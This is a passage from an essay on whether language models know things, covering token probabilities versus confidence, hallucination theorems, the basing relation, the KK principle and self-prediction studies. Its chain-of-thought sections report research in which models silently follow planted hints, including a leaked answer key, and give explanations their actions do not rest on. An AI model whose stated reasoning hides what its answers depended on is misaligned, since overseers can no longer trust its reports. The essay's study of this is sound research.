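The objection to language models confuses the probability that a word comes next with confidence that a claim is true. Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that a model's output probabilities estimate how likely each token is to come next. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.85 after "The capital of France is", and gives most of the rest to words such as "a" and "located". The remaining 0.15 is not a 15% chance that the capital is somewhere else. Similarly, a high probability for "cheese" after "In the story, the moon was made of" does not express confidence that the real moon is made of cheese.

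Researchers can get closer to measuring a model's confidence in a claim by asking the model whether the claim is true or false and reading the probability it gives to "True". Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but warn that this and similar methods may not measure that confidence correctly.

Someone who concludes from the odds that their lottery ticket lost is using those odds as evidence. A language model asked for the capital of France need not reason from the probability of the word "Paris" to the conclusion that Paris is the capital. The probability is part of how the model produces its answer, not its evidence for it. Whether the answer resembles the belief about the ticket therefore depends on what made "Paris" probable.

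### Reports and base rates

Many people have written that Paris is the capital of France because it is, and their texts shaped the model's weights. If the capital had long been Lyon, they would have written "Lyon", and the model would very probably have answered "Lyon". If "Paris" turned out to be wrong despite all those reports, we would want an explanation, such as a huge hoax or a fault in the training data. On all three accounts, this answer therefore belongs with the newspaper and the eyewitness.

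An obscure person's birthday is different. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July (or 7 March, if it put the month first), 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. A correct answer would have been a lucky guess.

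The lottery problem arises when a model is asked whether a stranger was born on, say, 7 March. With no information about the person, the model can answer "no" and be right 99.7% of the time, but it would have given the same answer if 7 March had been the person's birthday. Guessing the date of the birthday does not raise this problem, because a guess has only about one chance in 365 of being right.

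Models can also rely on base rates, meaning how common something is in a group. A model asked for the native language of an Okayama shopkeeper it has never read about will probably answer "Japanese". Vandenburgh describes a person who similarly assumes that whoever holds a job belongs to the social group most likely to hold it. Such an answer can be accurate, but it is based on information about the group, not the individual. The model might still know that most people in Okayama speak Japanese, so it could know that the shopkeeper *probably* does.

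| Answer | Did the fact help cause it? | Would the model probably have answered differently if it were false? | Would a mistake call for special explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger was not born on 7 March | No | No | No |
| An unknown shopkeeper in Okayama speaks Japanese | No | No | No |
| A birthday the model retained from one accurate obituary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

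The last row shows that a fact does not have to be common for a model to know it. How much evidence repetition adds depends on whether the reports are independent. Suppose a country's capital is one of two cities, equally likely at first, and each writer has a 90% chance of naming the right one. If five writers independently name the same city, the odds in its favour are 9⁵ to 1, or 59,049 to 1. If four of them copied the fifth, the odds are only 9 to 1. Yet training on either set of pages may make a model about equally likely to predict the city's name as the next word.

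A rare fact can also leave a weak trace in a model. After reading one obituary, a model might give the correct date a probability of 0.30 and each of the other 364 dates about 0.002. A probability of 0.30 is far below the probability that a lottery ticket loses, but the model's answer depends on the obituary. Another reason to doubt that the model knows the date is that at a temperature of 1 it would usually give a wrong one.

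### Facts that appear only once

Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech have tried to prove how often models will get such facts wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) linked the rate of hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that are asked questions and can answer "I don't know".

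The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collection contains ten statements of people's birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two other people. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements about someone who appears only once, is 20%. By Turing's estimate, the next statement from the same source also has about a 20% chance of being about someone not yet in the collection.

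In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to produce statements like those in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in new text of this kind belong to people who don't appear in the training text, a model that imitates the text will state birthdays for such people too. It cannot work out the dates, so nearly all of them will be wrong.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

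- each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions, so there are no patterns to learn;
- the training text contains no errors, though it may contain "I don't know";
- the test questions come from the same source as the training questions, and there is only one way to write each fact.

Let s be the singleton rate, N the number of training examples, and m the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

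s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to its more probable responses and how often those responses occur in the source of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise simply rescaling these probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

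For birthdays, m is 364. If the singleton rate is 20%, there are 100 million examples and δ is zero, the error rate is at least

0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.180, or 18%.

With a million examples, the guarantee falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 it is of no use because the third term alone is about 0.9. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to s, so with 100 million examples the best calibrated model would have an error rate between 18% and about 20%.

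A model could remember every birthday in its training data, including those that appeared once, and still have this error rate because it gets wrong the birthdays of people who did not appear at all. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the model knows the date from the obituary. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., 2026) contrasts birthdays with national capitals, which models rarely get wrong because every capital appears many times.

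Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction in controlled simulations and found that errors rose roughly in line with the singleton rate. They also deliberately made some models less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the rate of hallucination.

### What the theorem leaves out

The first assumption limits the theorem to facts without patterns, so it does not cover answers that a model can work out from what it has learned. For example, a model that has learned to subtract can solve a subtraction problem that was not in its training text, and a model that has learned who someone's parents are can often work out who their siblings are.

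Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the original 2023 framework has no real notion of truth. It counts a statement as a fact if it could occur in the source of the training text, and treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be facts. They say some of its other assumptions, such as error-free data, are significant simplifications, but argue that the conclusion would still hold, or be stronger, under more realistic ones.

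They also question how much calibration matters. In their version, a model will very probably hallucinate if it gives enough probability to statements outside its training data, whether or not it is calibrated. Making a model less calibrated won't by itself solve the problem if the model still invents birthdays.

Kalai and colleagues agree that a model can avoid hallucination by abstaining. A program could answer some questions using a database and a calculator, say "I don't know" to the rest, and never hallucinate. They therefore think hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They think hallucinations persist in finished assistants largely because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's score.

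Other researchers think the main problem is limited memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that has seen every true fact and may reject any claim it doesn't recognise. They prove that a model with too little memory does best by being confident about some false claims as well as the true ones. If true claims are rare among plausible ones, a model that accepts every true claim and a share ε of the false ones must store about

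log₂(1/ε) bits per fact.

Accepting one false claim in a thousand takes about 10 bits per fact, and one in a million takes about 20. Even the first of these error rates is worse than it sounds. Each person has 364 false birthdays, so if the errors are independent, the chance that the model accepts at least one of them is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁴ ≈ 31%.

For nearly a third of people, the model would accept a false birthday as readily as the true one, so it is doubtful that the model knows those birthdays, even though the correct dates were in its training data. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a fact being in the training data and a model storing enough information to recall it.

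Learning general rules can make the shortage worse. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, trained small networks on invented facts and on rules for combining them, such as "a father's mother is a grandmother". When they added rules without adding facts, networks of a given size accepted more false claims. Larger networks did better. These tasks were artificial, so they don't measure how often current models confuse real people's birthdays.

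### Human memory and perception

People also learn from statistics. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France have heard it many times and could not say when they learned it. Human vision relies on regularities too. People see a shaded patch as a bump or a dent partly because they unconsciously assume that light comes from above.

Enoch and colleagues also point out that the eyewitness's evidence has a success rate, just as the market share does. Of every hundred buses she identifies as blue in similar conditions, about thirty belong to other companies. If relying on statistics were enough to rule out knowledge, people would know very little about the world.

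This reply defeats the general objection that a model cannot know anything because it learned by prediction. It doesn't show that any particular answer is knowledge, because people also sometimes rely on base rates. A tired proofreader may read "recieve" as "receive" because he expects the correct spelling. When the word is spelled correctly, he is right about it, but he would have seen the same thing if it had been misspelled, so he doesn't know from looking that the spelling is correct.

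A model can fail in the same way when it uses expectations about a group in place of missing information about a person. Researchers could test for this by training copies of a model on text that differs only in one person's birthday. If the answer changes with the text, the model has retained something about that person. If every copy gives the same date, the answer came from somewhere else, and none of the copies knew the birthday, even if one got it right.

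## Whether a model has reasons for its answers

A model that gives someone's correct birthday because it retained the date from an obituary is not guessing. But if a user asks how it knows, it cannot produce the obituary and may be unable to tell that there was one. This need not matter to a reliabilist, but internalists think it does, because they count only grounds available to the believer.

Having good grounds for a belief is not enough for knowledge either. Suppose a doctor has a laboratory report showing that her patient has measles. She thinks the report is good evidence, but she has been certain of the diagnosis since she dreamt about it, and would have stayed certain if the test had been negative. When a colleague asks why she believes it, she mentions the report. She has a good reason and gives it, but it is not why she holds the belief, and most people would deny that she knows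 the patient has measles.

Philosophers call the connection between a belief and the reasons for which it is held the basing relation. *Well-Founded Belief*, a collection of essays on the subject, treats the difference between having good reasons and basing a belief on them as crucial to epistemology. Similarly, a model's prompt may contain a good reason for an answer, and the model may write one out, without the answer depending on either.

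### What makes a belief rest on a reason

The most natural theory of what it is to base a belief on a reason is causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes it as the view that the reason must cause the belief in an appropriate way. Bondy's *Epistemic basing relation* (2017) describes three alternatives, and *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* combines two of the ideas. Each theory suggests a different test of whether a model has reasons for its answers.

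| Theory | A belief rests on a reason if | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | the reason causes the belief in the right way | Change the reason before the model answers |
| Dispositional | the believer would revise or drop the belief on losing the reason | Withdraw the reason afterwards and ask again |
| Doxastic | it seems to the believer to be a good reason | Ask the model whether the reason supports the answer |
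| Defence | the believer would cite it if asked | Ask the model why it gave the answer |
| Doxastic-causal | it causes the belief because the believer thinks it supports the belief | Change the reason, and also change whether it seems to support the answer |

The phrase "in the right way" is hard to define. Suppose a user pastes a page about Okayama into a prompt, and the page is so long that the program cuts an earlier sentence that falsely placed the Koraku-en Garden in Tokyo. When asked where the garden is, the model answers "Okayama" from memory. The page helped cause the right answer, but the answer is not based on what the page says. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

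Tests that only ask a model for its reasons are the easiest to pass. Suppose a doctor cites a test report as the reason for her belief and thinks it is good evidence, but would have believed the same thing if the result had been negative. She would pass such a test. Changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes is more informative, because it would show that her belief doesn't depend on the report.

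### Text in the prompt

A model most clearly has a reason for its answer when the reason is in the prompt. Cappelen and Dever say that if you tell ChatGPT what colour your car is and then ask it what colour the car is, its evidence is what you told it. That text is available to the network while it writes the answer, and you can check that the answer depends on the text by naming a different colour.

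Models do not always treat such evidence as they should. Bayesian epistemology, which studies how confidence should change with evidence, requires irrelevant evidence to leave confidence unchanged. If E has no bearing on a claim H, then

P(H | E) = P(H).

*From Evidence to Belief (2025)* found that models were confident and accurate when the prompt contained true, relevant evidence. Conflicting evidence produced inconsistent responses, and irrelevant evidence lowered both confidence and accuracy. Learning that Okayama is known for its peaches, for example, should not make anyone less sure that a particular garden is there.

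An answer can also depend on a part of the prompt that nobody would think to mention. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, read a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplied a random fraction by its first number, rounded down and added the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returned whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs, typically as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30 runs.

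The misleading names were therefore an important cause of the error. They may also have been Gemma's reason for its answer, though a poor one, since a hurried programmer might make the same mistake by trusting the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

Citations are harder to interpret than facts the user has just supplied. A model may answer from memory and add a source afterwards, in which case the source gives the reader a reason to believe the answer but was not the model's reason for giving it. Asking again without the cited document would help show whether the model relied on it, but not whether the document supports the claim.

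### Planted hints

A chain of thought appears to record the model's reasons for its answer. Researchers test whether it does by planting a hint in a question and, if the hint changes the answer, checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits this method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 put biasing features into prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers. These features influenced models' answers on hard reasoning tasks but did not appear in their explanations. In 2025 Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young reports that when a hint had influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

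Young then tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. The five hints that consisted of added text were influential 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the chain of thought as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases.

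| What the hint claimed | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this option was right | 53.9% |
| A data tag listed this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this option | 77.7% |
| Someone had found this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly better. The exact percentages depend on the method. Judging the same cases differently gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

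A model that doesn't mention a hint in its explanation has failed to give a reason, but it may still have one. A professor's opinion is a decent reason for choosing an answer, and a genuine answer key is an excellent one. Either may be a better reason than the argument the model writes down. A pattern in the position of the right answers is different because it has nothing to do with the subject of the question.

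A model may also mention a hint in its chain of thought but not in its final answer. Using a rough keyword search, Young found language about the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought and 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are usually summaries that omit most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer often won't learn what it depended on.

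All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, and nobody can know something false, so helpful hints matter more to whether models have knowledge. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Some of those omissions may not be misleading, because the model might have solved the puzzle without the hint. But the result suggests that a correct answer with a tidy derivation may depend less on the derivation than on something it leaves out.

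### Changing a written step

Planted hints reveal causes that a chain of thought omits, but not whether the steps it includes affect the answer. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* with problems that a model had solved correctly in several steps. They changed one step to something false, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there.

The false step led Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems. The figure was 22.3% on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The kind of change mattered much less than the difficulty of the task. Altering numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic problems led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

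On the easy problems, the model usually reached the right answer without mentioning the false step, so its answer did not depend on that step being correct. *Legibility is Not Interpretability (2026)* describes research with a similar implication, in which models kept writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer.

This does not prove that the original steps played no part. Someone who adds up a bill both on paper and in her head has two sufficient grounds for the total, and can ignore a slip in one of them. Cases where a false step produced a false answer are better evidence that the model based its answer on the written steps, since the false step clearly affected the answer. But these cases also show the model accepting a step it should have rejected. An ideal reasoner would rely on the true steps and catch the false ones. A small DeepSeek model that had learned from a reasoning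 model came closer to this, following false steps less often than Gemma did.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* argues that models' actions are systematically not based on the explanations they give. In one experiment, a model adjusted the settings of a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. Its changes succeeded 72% of the time, but only 41% of its explanations were right. It once recommended a change, saying it would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran about 1% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. When the task was choosing settings for training a neural network, 90% of the explanations were right but only 60% of the changes worked.

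These gaps do not establish that the model's actions were independent of its explanations. A mechanic who replaces a battery because of a mistaken diagnosis still acts on that diagnosis, and one who finds the real fault may be unable to repair it. To show independence, researchers would have to change the explanation and find that the action stayed the same. Jia and Mu did something close to this with individual steps.

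### Training data and the inclination to answer

When a user asks only for the capital of Mongolia, the prompt contains no evidence for the answer. The model can no longer access its training data, which is the obvious candidate for its reason.

People are often in the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who believes that tigers are native to Asia but has forgotten where they learned it. One view is that the belief still rests on the reason that originally caused it. Critics object that a reason the person no longer has cannot justify the belief. Alternatively, the person may have a new reason, which is that they feel sure and have usually been right when they felt sure. A model's confidence could give it a reason in the same way, but only if that confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

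Using the capital of Mongolia as an example, Cappelen and Dever consider the objection that models know nothing because they are cut off from the world and so have no justification. They reply that training text puts a model in contact with the world, because the language in it is itself in contact with the world. But they do not think training is just telling a model things, because a model does not understand English when training begins, and it ends up knowing some things that were not in the text and rejecting others that were. The point about English is weaker than it looks, because if a model understands English by the end of training, it must have come to understand it along the way. The text it processes after that might still count as testimony.

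Cappelen and Dever suggest that a model's inclination to continue a text in a certain way is evidence for the model, though not for us. They compare it to a native speaker's sense of grammar. English speakers notice at once that "a red big car" sounds odd, usually without being able to explain why. That sense comes from long exposure to the language, and it counts as evidence about grammar. Perhaps the inclination to write "Ulaanbaatar" is similarly a way of perceiving what the world is like. They call this a toy model and allow that the inclination may be evidence only in an extended sense.

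What native speakers find natural helps determine what is grammatical, but nobody's inclination to say "Ulaanbaatar" makes it the capital of Mongolia, so the comparison with grammar is less helpful than it seems. A model's inclination to give an answer is good evidence only if such inclinations are usually right, and a model can be just as inclined to state an invented birthday. The appeal to inclination therefore depends on reliability, and an internalist will ask what grounds the model has for trusting its inclinations.

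Cappelen and Dever also point out that models can give detailed reasons. In one of their examples, Claude works out how many results are possible in a race between four people if exactly two of them tie. There are 6 ways to choose the pair, and 3! = 6 ways to order the pair and the other two runners, so the answer is

6 × 6 = 36.

They grant that Claude might produce these steps on request without having used them to reach the answer, but they consider the steps good evidence that it did reason this way. The experiments with hints weaken that evidence most where the prompt contains a shortcut. Nothing in the race problem reveals the answer, though Claude could have memorised it.

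The states inside the network are the most direct causes of its answers, but internalists who require access will ask whether the model can access them. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. For each, a different model trained on the same data predicted the changes equally well, so the experiment gave no evidence of privileged access. Three tools for interpreting the network's internal activity also did not help an AI system make such predictions better than it could from the conversation alone.

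### Reflective justification

Hila argues that this lack of access deprives models of the most important kind of knowledge, reflective knowledge. On Hila's view, evidence justifies a belief only if the believer can reach it by reflecting. Reflective knowledge also requires being aware that the belief came from a reliable process. For example, you have reflective knowledge that there are different sizes of infinity if you follow the proof yourself, but not if you accept it only because experts have a proof.

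Hila grants that neural networks have something like what Sosa calls animal knowledge. But they have contact with the facts only through samples that people control, so in Hila's view they cannot supply a justification that people have not already given.

People do not meet this standard for most of their beliefs either. Hila acknowledges that engineers rely on equations and commuters rely on engineers. He proposes dividing the work, with people reflecting on the reasons in their own field and judging the reliability of their sources in others.

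That makes the contrast with models less sharp. A model that prefers an official page to an anonymous post does at least part of what Hila asks of the commuter. Hila claims that models cannot evaluate evidence, but the models in *From Evidence to Belief* distinguished relevant from irrelevant evidence to some extent, though they handled conflicts badly. The remaining argument is that a model may evaluate evidence without being aware of why it should, which matters only if knowledge requires such awareness.

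### Knowing without being able to say why

Externalists reply that knowledge cannot require the ability to cite reasons, because animals and young children know many things without citing any. Cappelen and Dever ask how a dog could know where its food bowl is if knowledge required such sophistication, and they challenge sceptics to say which difference between dogs and models prevents models from knowing.

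Internalists answer that the dog has seen the bowl, and that an experience can be an available ground even for an animal that cannot describe it. A model may have no experiences, so it could lack a kind of reason that the dog has.

An example in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* is a problem for the view that a belief can be based on a reason only if the believer has access to that reason. A bar shows its customers subliminal messages that it sells hot pretzels, and many of them come to believe it. If a customer responds reliably to such messages, the customer plausibly knows that the bar sells pretzels. The belief would then be based on a reason the customer is unaware of. A model's answer to a question about Mongolia could be based on its training text in the same way.

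Anyone who thinks the clairvoyant Norman has no justification will probably say the same about this customer. The example still helps to separate two complaints about models. A model that cannot identify the source of its answer fails the access requirement, but its answer may still depend on a good source.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs are the strongest case of a model producing reasons that anyone can inspect. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its checker accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results.

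Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, reported in *The Mathocalypse* in October 2026 that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. The conjecture is about how hard it is to find even approximately optimal solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said that the proof's construction is completely new. It is hard to describe such a proof as passing on knowledge that people had already justified. Hila accepts that models can find new patterns but holds that people must explain them before they count as knowledge. A checked proof already gives people an explanation to study, and it is correct whether or not they have studied it.

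Reasons that only look good are less secure than those a formal proof checker has verified. Readers can overlook a sign error in a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, but a checker would reject any step that the error made invalid. A checker cannot verify that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, so people still have to read that statement themselves.

A checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but not why the model believes it. Mathematicians often feel sure of a result long before they can prove it. The model might likewise have been confident of the theorem from the start and written the proof only because someone asked for one. The proof would then be like the doctor's laboratory report, an excellent reason for the belief, though the belief did not originally rest on it.

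A model can come to base a belief on a proof after forming it, and researchers could test whether this has happened. They could falsely tell the model that the proof checker has rejected line 40 of the proof. If the model withdraws its claim until it has re-examined the line, its confidence depends on either the proof or the checker's verdict. Relying on the verdict alone would be like trusting the answers at the back of a textbook, which is reasonable but doesn't require understanding why they are right. To find out which the model relies on, the researchers could remove the checker, drop one of the theorem's assumptions and ask the model which step now fails. A model that could reliably find the step would be using the proof itself.

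## Whether a model knows what it knows

A model that could tell which of its answers were knowledge could keep quiet about the rest. Epistemologists have long debated a related principle about people. According to the KK principle, whoever knows something also knows that they know it. If Kp means that someone knows p, then

Kp → KKp.

Many defenders prefer a weaker version, on which anyone who knows p is in a position to know that they know it. The stronger version seems to require infinitely many beliefs, because someone who knows p would have to believe that they know it, believe that they know that they know it, and so on.

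### Conclusive evidence and reliable processes

The logician Jaakko Hintikka defended KK in 1962, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his argument. Evidence for p is conclusive if, once you have it, no further inquiry could give you a reason to stop believing p. Suppose that knowing p requires conclusive evidence. If your evidence left open the possibility that you don't know p, further inquiry could reveal that you don't. That would give you a reason to stop believing p, so your evidence wouldn't be conclusive. Conclusive evidence for p must therefore also let you know that you know p.

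Hintikka made this claim only for a very demanding concept of knowledge, which requires evidence that makes further inquiry pointless. He had doubts about the concept, because such evidence also ends discussion. Hardly anything that people or models say about capitals and gardens meets this standard.

Externalists usually reject the KK principle, which says that anyone who knows p also knows that they know p. If knowledge depends on a reliable process, someone can know p without being able to find out that the process is reliable. A model that reliably recalls facts about Japanese gardens may know where Koraku-en is, but it might need something like a benchmark result to learn that its recall is reliable. KK also seems to imply that dogs and toddlers know nothing, because they have no concept of knowledge to apply to themselves.

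### Williamson's argument from margins for error

Williamson's argument against KK starts from the limits of people's ability to tell similar things apart. Égré (2006), in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, sets it out line by line. The short-sighted Mr Magoo is looking at a distant tree. He can see that it is not 0 inches tall, but he cannot distinguish heights that are an inch apart. The argument has four premises:

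1. If Magoo knows that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall. If it were, it would look the same to him as a tree of i inches, and he could not rule that height out.
2. Magoo knows that his eyesight has this limit, so he knows premise 1.
3. If Magoo knows something, he knows that he knows it (KK).
4. Magoo knows whatever follows logically from things he knows.

Suppose the tree is 66 inches tall. Magoo knows that it is not 0 inches tall, and by KK he knows that he knows this. He also knows that if he knows the tree is not 0 inches tall, then it is not 1 inch tall. By premise 4, he therefore knows that it is not 1 inch tall. The same steps then apply to 2 inches, 3 inches, and so on. After 66 rounds, he knows that the tree is not 66 inches tall. But the tree is 66 inches tall, and nobody can know something false. At least one premise must therefore be false, and Williamson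 rejects KK. Hornischer's proof about robust behaviour proceeds from one input to the next in much the same way.

A second version uses safety, the condition that a belief could not easily have been false. In *Transparency and the KK Principle*, Das and Salow suppose that Magoo could easily make the same judgement about a tree up to five inches shorter. The most he can know about a 100-inch tree is then that it is at least 95 inches tall, and the most he can know about a 98-inch tree is that it is at least 93. If he looks at the 100-inch tree and believes that he *knows* it is at least 95 inches tall, he is right. But he could easily have believed the same thing about the 98-inch tree and been wrong, so this second belief is not safe. With each further level of knowledge, the minimum height he can be sure of drops by another five inches.

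| What Magoo can have | Strongest claim about the 100-inch tree |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | At least 95 inches |
| Knowledge that he knows | At least 90 inches |
| Knowledge that he knows that he knows | At least 85 inches |

A model could be in the same position. Suppose that, when asked where the garden is, it correctly answers "Okayama" if the question contains up to six spelling mistakes, but guesses wrongly if there are seven. If questions that differ by one mistake count as close cases, the model can know the answer with up to five mistakes. With exactly five, it knows where the garden is. But if it also believes that it knows, it could easily have believed this with six mistakes, when its answer would have been correct but would not have been knowledge.

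### A defence of KK

Égré replies that Magoo's knowledge of the tree is visual but his knowledge of his eyesight is not, so the two need not have the same margin for error. If we separate these kinds of knowledge, Magoo can still infer "not 1 inch" from "not 0 inches". But he knows this conclusion by reflection rather than by sight, so premise 1, which is about what he sees, does not apply to it and the series of inferences stops.

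Das and Salow start from how people find out what they know. Someone packing for a holiday wonders whether to take an address book. They go through their friends, recall where each one lives, and conclude that they know all the addresses. They think about the addresses, not about their own mind. Das and Salow describe this as following the rule "if p, believe that you know p." Anyone who applies the rule to something they know will correctly believe that they know it.

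The difficulty is that Magoo could apply the rule to something he merely believes, as he would in front of the 98-inch tree. Das and Salow answer that a false belief makes another belief unsafe only if both have the same basis. If Magoo's belief is based on applying the rule to something he knew, the false belief has a different basis and does not make his belief unsafe.

Williamson objects in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* that "same" is the wrong relation. His example is an unmarked clock face with one hand, seen from a distance. A viewer's belief about where the hand points should have the same basis as the belief they would have formed if the hand had been one degree further on. Otherwise the second belief could not help to test the first. But if each one-degree step preserves the basis, so do 180 of them, and a belief about a hand at 12 o'clock would have the same basis as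 one about a hand at 6. The only other option that treats all positions alike gives each position its own basis, and then no belief could count against another. Williamson concludes that what matters is whether beliefs have *similar* bases. Similarity does not carry over from step to step, because many small differences can add up to a large one, so the argument against KK works again.

Williamson's reply is convincing, because safety was always about what happens in similar cases. But denying KK causes problems. Das and Salow point out that it is odd to say "It is raining, but I take no stance on whether I know that it is." Dorst argues in *Abominable KK Failures* that if KK fails, people could sometimes properly assert "If I don't know it, p", which sounds even worse.

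For users of language models, less depends on this dispute than one might expect. A model that followed Das and Salow's rule would claim to know where the garden is whether it believed "Okayama" or "Tokyo". KK covers only cases in which someone does know. To decline the right questions, a model has to recognise when it does *not* know, which would require something closer to

¬Kp → K¬Kp.

This principle, called negative introspection, is much less plausible than KK. People who are mistaken usually have no idea that they lack knowledge.

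### Predicting right answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well models can assess themselves. They first measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the options were lettered and the model could see them all before choosing.

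Calibration alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A model that gets 76% of its answers right could report 76% confidence in each one. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained models to predict which questions they could answer. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained an extra output of the network to estimate the share that would be right. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". The table uses a measure called AUROC to show how well P(IK) separated questions that their largest model could answer from those it could not. AUROC is the probability that a question the model could answer gets a higher score than one it could not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

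| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| School-level word problems (not used in training) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ability carried over only partly to new kinds of question. The model trained on trivia gave low scores to nearly every story-completion question. But P(IK) also responded sensibly to information that had not appeared in training. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

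Despite its name, P(IK) estimates how often the model will be right, not whether it knows the answer. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 (one that is neither 1 nor a prime).

### Difficult questions and familiar names

A model could also predict its own success by judging how hard a question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same size and design that had learned from different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it could answer than on those that only the other could: 46% against 41% for model A, and 48% against 41% for model B. So each model had some information about itself in particular, but not much. A predictor built from model B also forecast model A's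 successes as well as one built from A itself, but a predictor built from A did not forecast B's successes as well as one built from B.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well a separate network could predict whether LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, would answer a question correctly. The network had 22.7 million weights, too few to hold many facts. It was given only the questions, and a classifier learned from examples which ones LLaMA tended to get right. On six sets of questions, it reached AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83.

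The outsider could do this because the questions contained clues about whether LLaMA would answer correctly. If LLaMA is good at science and bad at history, the subject of a question is enough for a fair prediction. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess correctly than open ones. Some questions also had several right answers but only one on the marking sheet. For example, the sheet listed only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so LLaMA would be marked wrong for any other correct answer.

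On the ParaRel question set, a classifier that read LLaMA's internal activity predicted whether it would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a classifier that saw only the questions. When Seo and colleagues tested both on subjects that had not come up in training, the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.58. Most of the first score had therefore come from the questions, but the internal activity also contained information that the questions did not. A simpler method, which used the probabilities LLaMA gave its leading candidates when told to answer in one word, did slightly better on the new subjects, with an AUROC of 0.73. The internal activity's advantage over the questions alone was much smaller when the questions needed long answers.

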